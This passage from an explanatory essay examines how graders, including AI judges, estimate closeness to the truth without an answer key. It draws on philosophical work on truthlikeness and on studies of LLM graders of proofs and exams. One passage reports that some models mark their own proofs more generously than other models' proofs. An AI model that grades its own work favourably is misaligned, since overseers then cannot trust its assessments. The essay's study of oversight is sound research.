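| What was the contaminant? | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Where did it come from? | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| How did it enter the water? | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| What was the weather? | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The doctor gives two points for each of the first two questions and one for each of the others, so P's expected score is 3.5 and Q's is 1.8. The engineer reverses the weights, so P's expected score is 2.5 and Q's is 3.0. They disagree just as they did when they had the answer key, again because they weight the questions differently.

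New evidence could also change the engineer's ranking more easily than the doctor's. If new weather records made a dry spell and heavy rain equally likely, P would move ahead by 3.1 to 2.4 on the engineer's scheme, while the doctor would rank P first either way.

Proofs do not divide neatly into items, but the general formula still applies. Suppose the examiner of the failed proofs of the Erdős–Straus conjecture would give Proof A three marks out of ten for the cases it covers. Proof B would get nine marks if its unproved lemma is true and none if it is false. B's expected mark is nine times the examiner's credence in the lemma, so B should rank higher if that credence is above one third. The examiner does not need to prove the lemma, but does need a credence in it that is consistent with their other beliefs. For example, since the lemma would complete a proof of the conjecture, their credence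 in the lemma cannot be higher than their credence in the conjecture.

Mathematics also raises a difficulty that the weather does not, because standard probability theory requires someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them. The lemma therefore has probability 1 if it follows from the axioms and 0 if its negation does. A credence of 0.4 is sensible for a person who does not know which, but the standard theory does not explain how to arrive at that number.

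### Why the probability of an answer is the wrong measure

Without an answer key, a grader can still estimate how likely each answer is to be true, but that probability doesn't reliably measure how close the answer is to the truth. The most probable answer may be one that says almost nothing, and even an answer with no chance of being true may be very close.

The encyclopedia's article on scientific progress considers the case where only truth matters, so accepting a true answer is worth 1 and accepting a false one is worth 0. The expected value of accepting an answer is then the probability that it is true, and the best answers are those certain to be true, however little information they contain.

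*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, gives each statement a truth score from 0 to 1 that can be read as the probability that it is true. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful under the paper's definition. The researchers therefore also wanted answers to be informative, meaning that they reduce the uncertainty raised by the question.

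Probabilities are even less helpful when the grader already knows that every answer is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the example of the claim that there are seven planets. We know the claim is false, so its probability is zero, but no false answer is closer to the truth. In the weather example, suppose the grader learns that it is definitely hot. A, B and C all say "cold", so they all have a probability of zero. A is still clearly the best of them, with an expected error of 1.5, compared with 2.3 for B and 2.5 for C.

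Ranking answers by their probability of being completely true can put them in the wrong order of closeness to the truth. For example, a grader might compare two answers that each make 20 separate claims. The grader knows that the first answer has 19 claims right and one wrong. Each claim in the second answer has an independent 50% chance of being right. The second answer ranks higher because it has about a one in a million chance of being completely true, and the first has none. Yet the second has an expected ten errors, compared with one in the first.

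A more specific answer can never be more probable than a vaguer one it implies, but it may have a higher estimated closeness to the truth, according to a PhilPapers summary of the subject. With the original credences, "it will rain" has a probability of 0.9 and "it will be rainy and windy" 0.54. On the average measure, their expected distances from the truth are 1.1 and 1.0, so the more specific answer is estimated to be closer. A grader who rewarded probability would prefer "it will rain", even though wind is more likely than not.

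Graders still need probabilities, but for the separate claims. To compare A with B, they need to estimate how likely it is to rain.

### What survives of the argument

Premise 3 uses "find out" misleadingly. A grader who can't be certain of the truth also can't be certain how close most answers are to it, but this doesn't rule out a reasonable estimate. Uncertainty doesn't stop people from estimating a coin's chance of landing heads, or a doctor from saying that a patient probably has an infection. Niiniluoto, in *Successful science without miracles*, treats a theory's expected closeness to the truth as a fallible guide to its actual closeness, just as its probability on the evidence is a fallible guide to whether it is true.

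Other critics object that these estimates change whenever the evidence changes. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, replies that claims about closeness to the truth are just as conjectural as claims about truth. He also distinguishes real progress, an increase in actual closeness, from estimated progress, an increase in expected closeness. Scientists can therefore be wrong about whether they have made progress.

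Part of Laudan's objection does not apply to graders. He was attacking the claim that scientific theories succeed because they are close to the truth. An estimate of closeness to the truth that is based on current scientific beliefs would be a poor explanation of why those beliefs succeed. Graders don't need such an explanation, because they are only trying to rank answers.

But Laudan was right that the estimates depend heavily on the beliefs behind them. Suppose the grader misreads the forecast and has a credence of 0.1 in rain when it should be 0.9. A now has 1.8 expected errors and B has 1.0, which reverses their order. The grader could not detect the mistake from the calculation. If it is raining, the grader will confidently prefer the worse answer.

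Better-informed graders can make the same kind of mistake. Niiniluoto accepts that the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, was well supported by the evidence of its day. His method lets historians re-estimate how close an old theory was to the truth by adding today's theories to the evidence. A grader can also re-mark an answer when more is known, but this doesn't help anyone who has to act on the first mark.

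A second problem is that the formula needs a complete list of possible truths. The weather example has only eight possibilities, but the true explanation of a strange illness may be one that nobody has thought of. An explanation that the grader leaves off the list has no effect on the estimate, however good it is.

If all the plausible explanations are similar, a grader can conclude that they are close to the truth only if no possible explanation has been left out. *Partial convergence and approximate truth* (1994) considers an ideal case in which scientists have every logically possible theory that fits all the data. If these theories all resembled each other, they would all be close to the truth, because one of them must be true. Nobody would have to know which one, or how probable each one was. A doctor who has thought of three similar diagnoses can't assume that the correct diagnosis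 resembles them, because it may be one the doctor hasn't considered.

Finally, the grader may not know which items to count. In the usual terms, a grader who knows it is raining can rank A above B. In David Miller's terms, A and B differ only over whether the weather is minnesotan, which on a rainy day depends on whether it is hot. A grader who is certain of the rain and thinks it is probably hot would therefore rank B above A in these terms.

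A grader who is unsure which terms are right can assign a probability to each set of terms, as the encyclopedia suggests. Suppose the grader is certain it is raining and 80% confident it is hot. A then has 1 fewer expected error than B in the usual terms and 0.6 more in Miller's. If an error counts equally in both, A should rank higher as long as the grader is more than 37.5% confident that the usual terms are right. The grader can now rank the two, but needs credences about which facts matter as well as about the facts themselves.

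### When the estimates become accurate

Under some conditions, expected closeness gets nearer and nearer to actual closeness as evidence accumulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result of this type for a simple world in which every individual belongs to one of a fixed number of kinds. Each possible truth is a list of the kinds that exist. The result requires the following:

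- The number of possible kinds is finite.
- Every possible list has a probability above zero at the start.
- The evidence is correct and eventually includes an example of every kind that exists.

A possibility that starts with zero probability keeps it, whatever the evidence. An earlier method by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave every universal generalisation a probability of zero in an infinite universe, so observers using it could never become more confident that, say, all metals conduct electricity. Jaakko Hintikka's method avoids this problem by giving each list of kinds an equal probability at the start.

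Because the number of kinds is finite, observers must eventually stop finding new ones. Each further observation then makes the longer lists less probable, since they include kinds that have not appeared. The probability of the list with only the observed kinds approaches 1, so that list gets nearly all the weight in the average, and each answer's expected closeness to the truth approaches its closeness to that list. If the observers have seen every kind that exists, that list is the truth.

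A grader's estimates can settle on the wrong value if the evidence is one-sided. Suppose researchers want to know whether an island has day-active animals, night-active animals, or both. They give each possibility a probability of one third and visit only in daylight. They also assume that if the island has both types, each sighting is equally likely to be of either. Ten sightings of day-active animals then raise the probability that there are no night-active animals to about 0.999, and more daytime visits would only make the researchers more confident. If the island does have night-active animals, they will give low marks to the answer that says so. A grader whose only evidence comes from the answers under review could make the same mistake.

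Philosophers have worked out this result in detail only for very simple languages, which can describe the properties of individuals but not the relations between them. It does not cover mathematical proofs or most scientific theories. It also describes what happens in the long run, not how much evidence a grader needs before an estimate is accurate enough to use.

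## How well graders do without an answer key

Expected closeness depends on the grader's credences, but the theory doesn't cover how good real graders' credences are. Researchers test this in hidden-key experiments. In one example, a sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot.

The design goes back to a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her example was people with no medical training trying to get reliable medical advice from a language model. They lack the knowledge to judge its answers, as everyone would when supervising a more capable system, but a doctor can catch their mistakes.

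The 2022 trial was simpler and used two groups of five people. One group had five minutes per question to consult a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take at least 15 minutes to read. Because the questions were multiple choice, the trial measured only how often people chose the right option, not whether they knew which wrong option was closest to the truth. Many later experiments have the same limitation.

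### Removing the key

Another way to measure how much an answer key helps is to have the same grader mark the same answers with and without it. Jhen-Ke Lin did this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin ran two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at three levels of reasoning effort each, and all six configurations answered every question and then graded the whole set. Lin also added a blank paper and a paper copied from the official answers. With the full rubric, which here includes the official answer, the graders always gave the blank paper zero and gave the official answers 99% of the marks on average.

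To measure how far the graders agreed, Lin used the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

**ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)**

An ICC of 1 means it makes no difference who grades an answer, and an ICC of 0 means the score depends entirely on the grader and chance. If the variance between answers is 4 and everything else adds 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. If the answers were more alike, with a variance of 1, the ICC would be 0.5, even though the graders disagreed no more than before.

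Lin had the same configurations regrade the same answers to 12 of the questions, removing the rubric in two stages. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer gave an ICC of 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric, so the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer too lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by an average of 0.074 of full marks. The copied official answers, which should have earned full marks, got 0.957 of full marks.

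Without the key, the scores of better and worse answers stayed as far apart as with it on a mathematics question and a civics question that the graders could work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the key, the scores kept about a third of their original spread. Reasoning effort also mattered more without the key. With the full rubric, extra effort changed a grader's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. Without the key, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric scores by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

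This supports the idea that a grader without a key has to answer the question before grading responses to it. But the experiment covered only 12 questions, which the graders marked once under each condition, and no human marked any of the answers. The ICC also measures only agreement, so six graders could agree perfectly and all be wrong. The blank and copied papers test only the two ends of the scale.

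In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested whether graders can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Four small language models rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions. Without an answer key, the correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30.

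The second gap probably overstates how much a key helps in ordinary grading. The correct answers being graded came from the benchmarks themselves, so a model with the key only had to notice that the answer matched it. The test also provides little evidence about partly correct answers. The scale reserved a rating of 3 for answers that mix correct and incorrect claims, but the researchers checked the scale only with answers that were either right or wrong.

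The study's main aim was to test whether other people's opinions affect a grader. The four models rated the same answers with and without comments from six simulated people. Mistral's model gave higher ratings when all six supported the correct answer and lower ratings when all six supported a wrong one, regardless of which answer it was grading. Google's and Meta's models did the opposite. Even without the comments, the four models agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

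A reference may help less when graders have to rank answers by quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on several kinds of long text. When the models judged whether a chain of reasoning had reached the correct answer, a reference raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 60% to 89% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%. When they chose the more insightful of two clinical reviews, it raised DeepSeek's agreement with experts only from 46% to 48%, and GPT-5.2's from 41% to 44%. On one set of research reports, a reference helped GPT-5.2 considerably but made DeepSeek slightly worse. These rankings don't measure closeness to the truth, because experts value insight and organisation for other reasons, but they suggest that gains on right-or-wrong questions may not carry over to other kinds of grading.

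### High scores and ties

Without a reference, graders tend to give high scores that are close together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Each prompt had a preferred answer and a rejected one. Two of the strongest graders gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

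The ratings also changed from run to run. The most consistent models gave their own most common rating 70–80% of the time, and some others did so only 40–50% of the time. When scores are so close together, a one-point change is often enough to reverse their order.

Ties were more common than reversals. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher than the other in 50.1% of cases, the same in 42.5%, and lower in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to about 27% but increased reversals to about 12%.

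Some of these ties hide information the model has. Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it will usually write 7, but the weighted average is 7.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on these averages ordered pairs of answers at least as well as ordinary ratings, with average gains of up to 5 percentage points. A grader that has to give a whole number may therefore seem worse at ranking answers than it is. However, the preferences in the test of ties came from GPT-4, an older model, so agreement with them is weak evidence of agreement with the truth.

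Verdicts of partial correctness are especially unstable. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran four automatic graders twice on up to 427 answers. The graders changed their verdicts most often when they had first called an answer partly correct, less specific than the reference, or impossible to judge, and much less often when they had called it correct or incorrect. The human labels were only correct or incorrect, so they can't be used to check which of the partial verdicts were right.

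### Ordering flawed proofs

Mathematical proofs provide the best evidence about ordering imperfect answers, because experts often mark them on a scale from 0 to 7. Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs, one by each of three AI models for each of 145 competition problems. Even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so most of the proofs had serious flaws.

Six models then graded the proofs with four amounts of help: none, a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. The researchers measured how well each grader ordered the three proofs of the same problem, using Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, this is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. If experts give three proofs 6, 3 and 1 and a grader gives them 6, 2 and 4, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is 1/3. Random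 ordering would average 0. (The researchers used a version that adjusts for ties.)

The table gives tau for each kind of help, then how many points too high the grader's marks were on average.

| Grader | No help | Reference | Marking scheme | Both | Too high, no help | Too high, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
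| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

All six graders did better than chance without any help. If there were no ties, o3's tau of 0.44 would mean it ordered 72% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% when it had both the reference and the marking scheme. DeepSeek-R1 would have ordered only 55% correctly without help. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

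The help mattered more for weaker graders. Tau for the six models ranged from 0.10 to 0.44 without help and from 0.43 to 0.53 with both kinds. GPT-4o is the closest of the six to an overseer supervising a stronger system, because all the proofs came from more capable reasoning models. It ranked the proofs poorly without help but almost as well as o3 with both kinds, though its marks were still 1.8 points too high.

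Removing the help hurt o3's marks more than its ranking of the proofs. Its average error rose about 75%, from 0.96 points to 1.68, while tau fell from 0.50 to 0.44. Marks can be wrong without affecting the ranking, because adding the same amount to every proof's mark leaves the order unchanged. Lacking a key may therefore matter less to an overseer who only needs to choose the better of two answers than to one who needs to know how good each answer is.

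But graders don't over-mark every proof by the same amount. Without help, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with the reference and marking scheme. If its marks with those aids were right, a proof worth 1 point would get about 2.7 and a proof worth 6 would get about 5.2. The gap between them would shrink from 5 points to 2.5, so a smaller random error could reverse their order.

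Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without a reference or marking scheme struggles to judge how much progress a proof has made, which is what the examiner of the Erdős–Straus proofs needs to know. The values of tau may also overstate how well a grader would order those proofs, because they include pairs in which one proof is essentially correct, and these may be easier to order than two failures.

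In this study the marking scheme usually helped more than the reference solution, whereas in Lin's the detailed criteria added nothing once graders had the official answer. The kinds of question may explain the difference. The official answer to a short exam question contains most of what a grader looks for. A complete proof shows one way to solve the problem, but not how many points a partial proof deserves, especially one that takes a different approach.

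A marking scheme also shows the grader how the experts divided up the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different marking scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'. Some of the apparent error of a grader without a scheme may therefore come from weighting parts of the answer differently than the experts did.

To study the grading of flawed proofs specifically, Ospanov and colleagues introduced errors into correct solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 versions that each deserved a chosen mark. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by its square, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

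The best model reached a kappa of 0.53 without a reference solution or marking scheme, while two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 even when given both, and two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without that help. These models often failed to follow the official solution and made things up instead.

Training on marked examples did little to improve blind grading. Ospanov and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen3.5 model on artificially damaged proofs with known marks. Given the reference and marking scheme, the smaller version improved from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger from 0.36 to 0.47, but both ended below 0.1 when grading blind. Before training, the larger version's blind marks were 3.4 points too low on average. Training almost eliminated this bias, but its marks still barely distinguished better proofs from worse ones.

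These results do not establish how well a grader can rank two attempts at the same problem, because kappa was calculated from the pooled marks for all six problems. The errors were also ones that people had planted in good solutions, whereas an honest failed attempt may be structured differently from the start and may resemble no correct solution.

### Partial credit with the key available

Partial credit is hard to assign even with an answer key, so a grader's mistakes without one can't all come from not having it. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a reference solution and rubric and asked them to mark 224 real exam answers by high-school students. The best model exactly matched the experts' mark 38% of the time and was off by at least two points 26% of the time. A second person who marked 50 of the answers matched the original mark 82% of the time and was never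 two points away.

The models were better at grading AI-written answers to the same problems than students' answers. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts on 68% of the AI-written answers, compared with 38% of the students'. Mao and colleagues found that the students' mistakes were more varied and less predictable to a language model. Where Gemini and the experts disagreed most about the students' work, Gemini's most common mistake was misjudging how serious an error was, often giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

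The higher figure may be more relevant to overseers of AI systems, because they mostly grade AI-written answers. But it could overstate how well they will do when a system is much more capable than its grader, since such a system might make mistakes unlike those in the tests.

Average scores can hide errors in the marks of individual answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic grader of olympiad proofs that was given reference solutions and marking guidelines. Across 14 AI models, its average grades correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Yet among the 840 proofs, it often confused incorrect ones with partly correct ones. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average, and a grader that marks every model too generously can still rank the models correctly. The researchers recommended human checks whenever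 the grade of an individual proof matters.

*Hyperagents* (2026) examines the same grader's mistakes more closely. The grader tended to give extreme grades to proofs that deserved intermediate ones. The researchers' AI system produced a revised version that recognised 18.5 percentage points more of the "almost" correct proofs and 10.5 points more of the partly correct ones. However, the revised version recognised 6 points fewer of the fully correct proofs, and overall accuracy rose by only 4 points.

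Ma and colleagues found similar problems in their best grader, which used o3 with both kinds of help. When it was too generous, it had often rewarded a proof for following the rubric's structure or using sophisticated methods, even though a central claim was false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. A grader with this weakness would probably give Proof B a high mark whether or not its lemma was true.

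Some models grade their own work more generously than other models' work. With the reference and marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average and o3's proofs about right. DeepSeek-R1 marked its own proofs 1.0 point too high, but o3 marked its own slightly too low. The generosity resembles Laudan's worry that a grader will favour answers that repeat the grader's mistakes, although a preference for a familiar style would have the same effect.

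### How far human experts agree

Most of these tests compare graders with human markers, so the reliability of the human marks limits how accurate a grader can appear to be. In Ma and colleagues' collection, two or more experts marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Two people choosing marks from 0 to 7 at random would be that close 34% of the time. The experts had practised together and used the same marking scheme.

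Agreement is lower for research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), experts graded the overall progress of AI-written solutions from 0 to 3. Their grades matched exactly in 56% of comparisons and were within one point in 90%. The 90% figure is less impressive given that random marks on a four-point scale would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

One way to improve agreement between graders is to decide in advance how serious each kind of mistake is. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 experts with doctoral-level training to mark university-level proofs on a six-step scale, where a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25 and a presentation error earns 0.9. Two experts marked each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled any disagreement.

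Experts can disagree sharply about a single omission. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar exam gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that decided the case. The examiner who gave it 1 considered this omission decisive, while the one who gave it 7 thought the reasoning implied the missing section. Three AI judges gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. They agreed much more closely than the examiners did, but this doesn't make their marks more correct. This answer was one of only 15 that several examiners marked, and disagreement this large may be unusual.

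None of these studies compares experts with non-experts at ranking flawed answers. The people who assigned partial credit were mostly specialists, and the non-experts in Bowman and colleagues' trial only had to choose the right option, so there is little direct evidence about how well someone who could not solve a problem would rank two failed attempts at it. When experts disagreed in *IMProofBench*, the second grader had sometimes marked a solution incorrect because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. Automatic graders without a key are usually too generous, but this suggests that a human who doesn't know enough may reject an answer because it contains something unfamiliar.

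## Reference answers that are graded or incomplete

A grader who has no answer key can instead use other references, such as another model's answer, a set of deliberately damaged answers, a condition that any correct answer must meet, or an event that happens later. Some of these are graded references, which are sets of answers whose order of quality the grader knows or assumes without knowing the truth. Researchers have tried several of these references with real graders and one with simulated specialists, while others are still only ideas.

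### A better model's answer

The easiest substitute to obtain is an unconfirmed answer from a more capable model. The grader then scores other answers by their similarity to it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes two sets of instructions for AI judges that work this way. Under RefEval, the judge chooses which of two answers is closer to the reference in quality and content while still doing what the user asked. Under RefMatch, the judge considers only which answer is more similar to the reference. The paper reports clear improvements over earlier methods, which supplied a reference with little guidance on how to use it.

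However, an answer that is better than the reference must differ from it, and so loses marks. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and the reference is answer A ("cold, rainy and windy"). A perfect answer and answer B ("cold, dry and windy") each differ from the reference on one condition, so they get the same mark, even though B has two errors. A copy of A gets a higher mark than either.

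A grader who knows roughly how many errors the reference has can still draw some safe conclusions. If the reference has r errors, an answer that differs from it on d items has at least d − r errors and at most d + r. So answer X must be closer to the truth than answer Y if Y has over 2r more differences from the reference than X has. Even with one error in the reference, the gap has to be at least three, so a grader can use an imperfect reference to distinguish a good answer from a terrible one but can't reliably use it to rank two good ones.

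Grading by similarity to a reference causes the most trouble when the system under review is more reliable than the reference. Suppose the reference gets 80% of yes-or-no claims right, the system gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. Only the reference is right on 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of claims, and only the system is right on 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%. They disagree on 23% of claims, and the system is right in 83% of those disagreements, but a grader who marks by similarity counts them all against it. If the system got only 60% of claims right, the reference would be right in 73% of the disagreements. Similarity is therefore a sensible basis for grading weaker models, but an overseer of the strongest model available can't get a reference from a better one.

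In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested graders that used their own unconfirmed answers as references. Eleven models answered questions and then judged whether other, mostly weaker, models had answered them correctly. Without a reference, whether a model knew the answer to a question had little to do with how well it judged other models' answers. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, after controlling for whether the answer under review was correct. This is some evidence against the idea that grading without a key is no different from answering the question.

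When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, meaning that their verdicts depended much more on whether they had been right themselves. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, using their own answers helped only the judges that got more than about half the questions right. Lin and colleagues do not expect the same threshold on other tests, and they warn that a judge may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match the judge's own mistake.

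References that people wrote as answer keys can cause similar errors. When Feng and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched the reference, they rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The causes of those 48 errors included paraphrases, incomplete lists and references that were partly wrong. A looser matching rule rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

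In some subjects, even a correct reference is only one of several acceptable answers. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a legal solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from the model solution. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that AI judges with a single reference answer fail this requirement. No one has tested whether judges with a rubric written for the task would meet it.

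A grader could instead treat the reference as evidence. In the example with the 95% system, a disputed claim has a 0.83 probability of being right, so the grader would give it 0.83 credit, as the formula for expected closeness requires. The grader would need a fair estimate of how reliable both models are, and these studies did not test this approach.

### Planting errors

Another approach is to take one answer and deliberately add errors to it in steps, so that each version should be worse than the one before. This doesn't require knowing the truth, but if a claim is already false, a change meant to add an error may correct it instead.

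Suppose an answer consists of yes-or-no claims, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being right. Flipping one claim makes the answer worse 80% of the time and better 20%. Flipping three makes it worse if at least two were right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

| Claims flipped | Worse than the original | Equally good | Better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
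| 2 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0% | 5.8% |

Flipping two claims makes an answer worse less often than flipping one, because an even number of flips can leave the number of errors unchanged. But three flips are much less likely than one to improve the answer by accident, so a ladder with larger steps is more likely to be in the right order. A ladder with two steps of one claim each is in the right order 64% of the time, compared with 80% for two steps of three claims each.

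Wide spacing helps less if the original answer is poor. If each claim has only a 0.6 chance of being right, flipping three makes the answer worse 64.8% of the time. If the chance is 0.5, the order of the ladder is no better than random. Wide spacing also helps less if the claims depend on each other. If three claims all follow from one assumption that is 80% likely to be true, flipping all three makes the answer worse only 80% of the time.

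Numbers and names are safer to change than yes-or-no claims, because replacing a wrong date with a random one almost always leaves it wrong. Making three such changes makes the answer worse unless all three claims were already wrong, which happens about 0.8% of the time.

A ladder of reference answers can test whether a grader puts the rungs in the right order. It could also help to grade a new answer, by showing which rungs the answer is better than. Experiments have concentrated on testing graders. Grading new answers is closer to what an overseer needs, but the grader would still have to compare each new answer with every rung, and all answers better than the top rung would get the same mark.

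In *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) used sets of three answers, ranked by quality, to choose AI graders at IBM. The tasks involved COBOL, an old programming language that IBM's customers still use for important systems. One method plants realistic defects in a good program, such as a changed constant or a loop that runs once too often. Another produces worse summaries of programs by having a model copy the beginning of a good summary and then favour less likely words. In one example, the middle summary drifts into general remarks about COBOL, and the worst misdescribes what the program does.

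Each grader's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the better version a strictly higher mark. A grader that marks three versions 6, 4 and 4, from best to worst, gets two of the three pairs right and scores 0.67, because a tie counts as a failure. By comparing models and instructions this way, Fandina and colleagues raised the score from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks.

They also had more sensitive AI evaluators check each ladder, and discarded any whose scores contradicted the intended order. This removes ladders that went wrong, but probably also some that are right and hard to judge. If the evaluators and the graders under test share an error, the test can't reveal it.

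Some graders miss planted errors that look serious. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test with seven copies of a project about earthquakes, each with one planted error. The unchanged project averaged 95%. Only one error substantially lowered the mark, a script that generated random numbers and presented them as official measurements. A headline that misstated the main finding and a claim of cause and effect that the analysis didn't support each made little difference. The test used only one project, but it suggests that graders may fail to rank a graded set of reference answers correctly, even when the person who built the set knows which errors it contains.

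The size of a planted error is also hard to control. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o to write answers with errors that only an expert would notice, and then to rate the errors' subtlety from 1 to 5. After up to three further attempts, 431 of the 2,092 answers still fell short of the target rating of 4. The ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.12 in absolute value) with how difficult seven AI judges found the answers.

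People can't distinguish very fine steps either. In a pilot study for *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), human ratings reliably separated only six levels of a nine-level scale of error severity. If reference answers are graded in finer steps than that, their order may be correct but impossible for people to check.

How a grader uses reference answers at different quality levels also matters. Nagl reports a study in which attorneys ranked legal answers written at three levels of quality. Comparing the answers in pairs recovered their order better than scoring them with a rubric did.

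### Weaker models and less computation

A ladder can also consist of answers from models of different strengths, or from one model given different amounts of computation. Fandina and colleagues used weaker models to produce worse translations of COBOL programs. This method avoids artificial errors, but it assumes that more capable models give answers closer to the truth.

The assumption holds when the differences are large. *GAUGE* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations on tasks such as handling a retail customer's request. The worst configurations had limits so tight that they cut off the model's output or stopped the model before it could finish the task. An automatic check of the results, without an AI judge, gave these configurations an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.65 for the good and medium ones.

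Such a ladder may be too easy to grade. The crippled runs mostly stopped early, so checking whether a run had finished was a good guide to its quality. That check was useless on ordinary runs by models from six providers, because 96.5% of the failures ended normally. A grader could therefore order the artificial ladder by noticing unfinished work and still be unable to recognise a finished answer that is wrong.

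*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about computation from a system that repeatedly finds gaps in a proof and tries to repair them. On 30 research problems that mathematicians had already solved, the average score from three AI judges rose from 4.5 out of 10 after one round to 8.5 after six, with each further round adding less than the one before. But one of the judges was Claude Opus 4.8, which had also written the proofs, and mathematicians did not mark the proofs from each round.

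Mathematicians compared the full system with a weaker version that kept only summaries of its earlier work. They passed 25 of the full system's 30 proofs and 16 of the weaker version's. On 13 problems only the full system's proof passed, and on 4 only the weaker version's did. A grader who assumed that the full system's proof was better would have been wrong on 4 of these 17 problems, or 24%.

Spending more money did not reliably improve the results either. On the ten problems of First Proof's second batch, a run that cost $1,850 passed eight, and so did one that cost $3,571. Across different systems, cost was an even worse guide. One from UCLA passed three problems for $4,799, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also passed three, for $117. (A pass mark can't show whether the extra money improved the proofs that still failed.)

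More capable models can even be less truthful on questions with popular wrong answers. *TruthfulQA* found in 2021 that the largest models it tested were generally the least truthful, perhaps because they were better at reproducing common misconceptions. Those models are now very old, but the result shows that a capability ladder needs checking on the kind of question the overseer wants to grade.

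### Checks that do not need the answer

Scientists can often reject a formula without knowing the correct one. For example, a formula for acceleration must have units of acceleration and give sensible results in extreme cases. Suppose a block slides without friction down a slope at an angle θ. On a flat surface its acceleration must be 0, and on a vertical drop it must be g, the acceleration of a falling object. A grader could put both conditions in a rubric without knowing that the answer is g sin θ.

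Here are three wrong answers, all with the right units:

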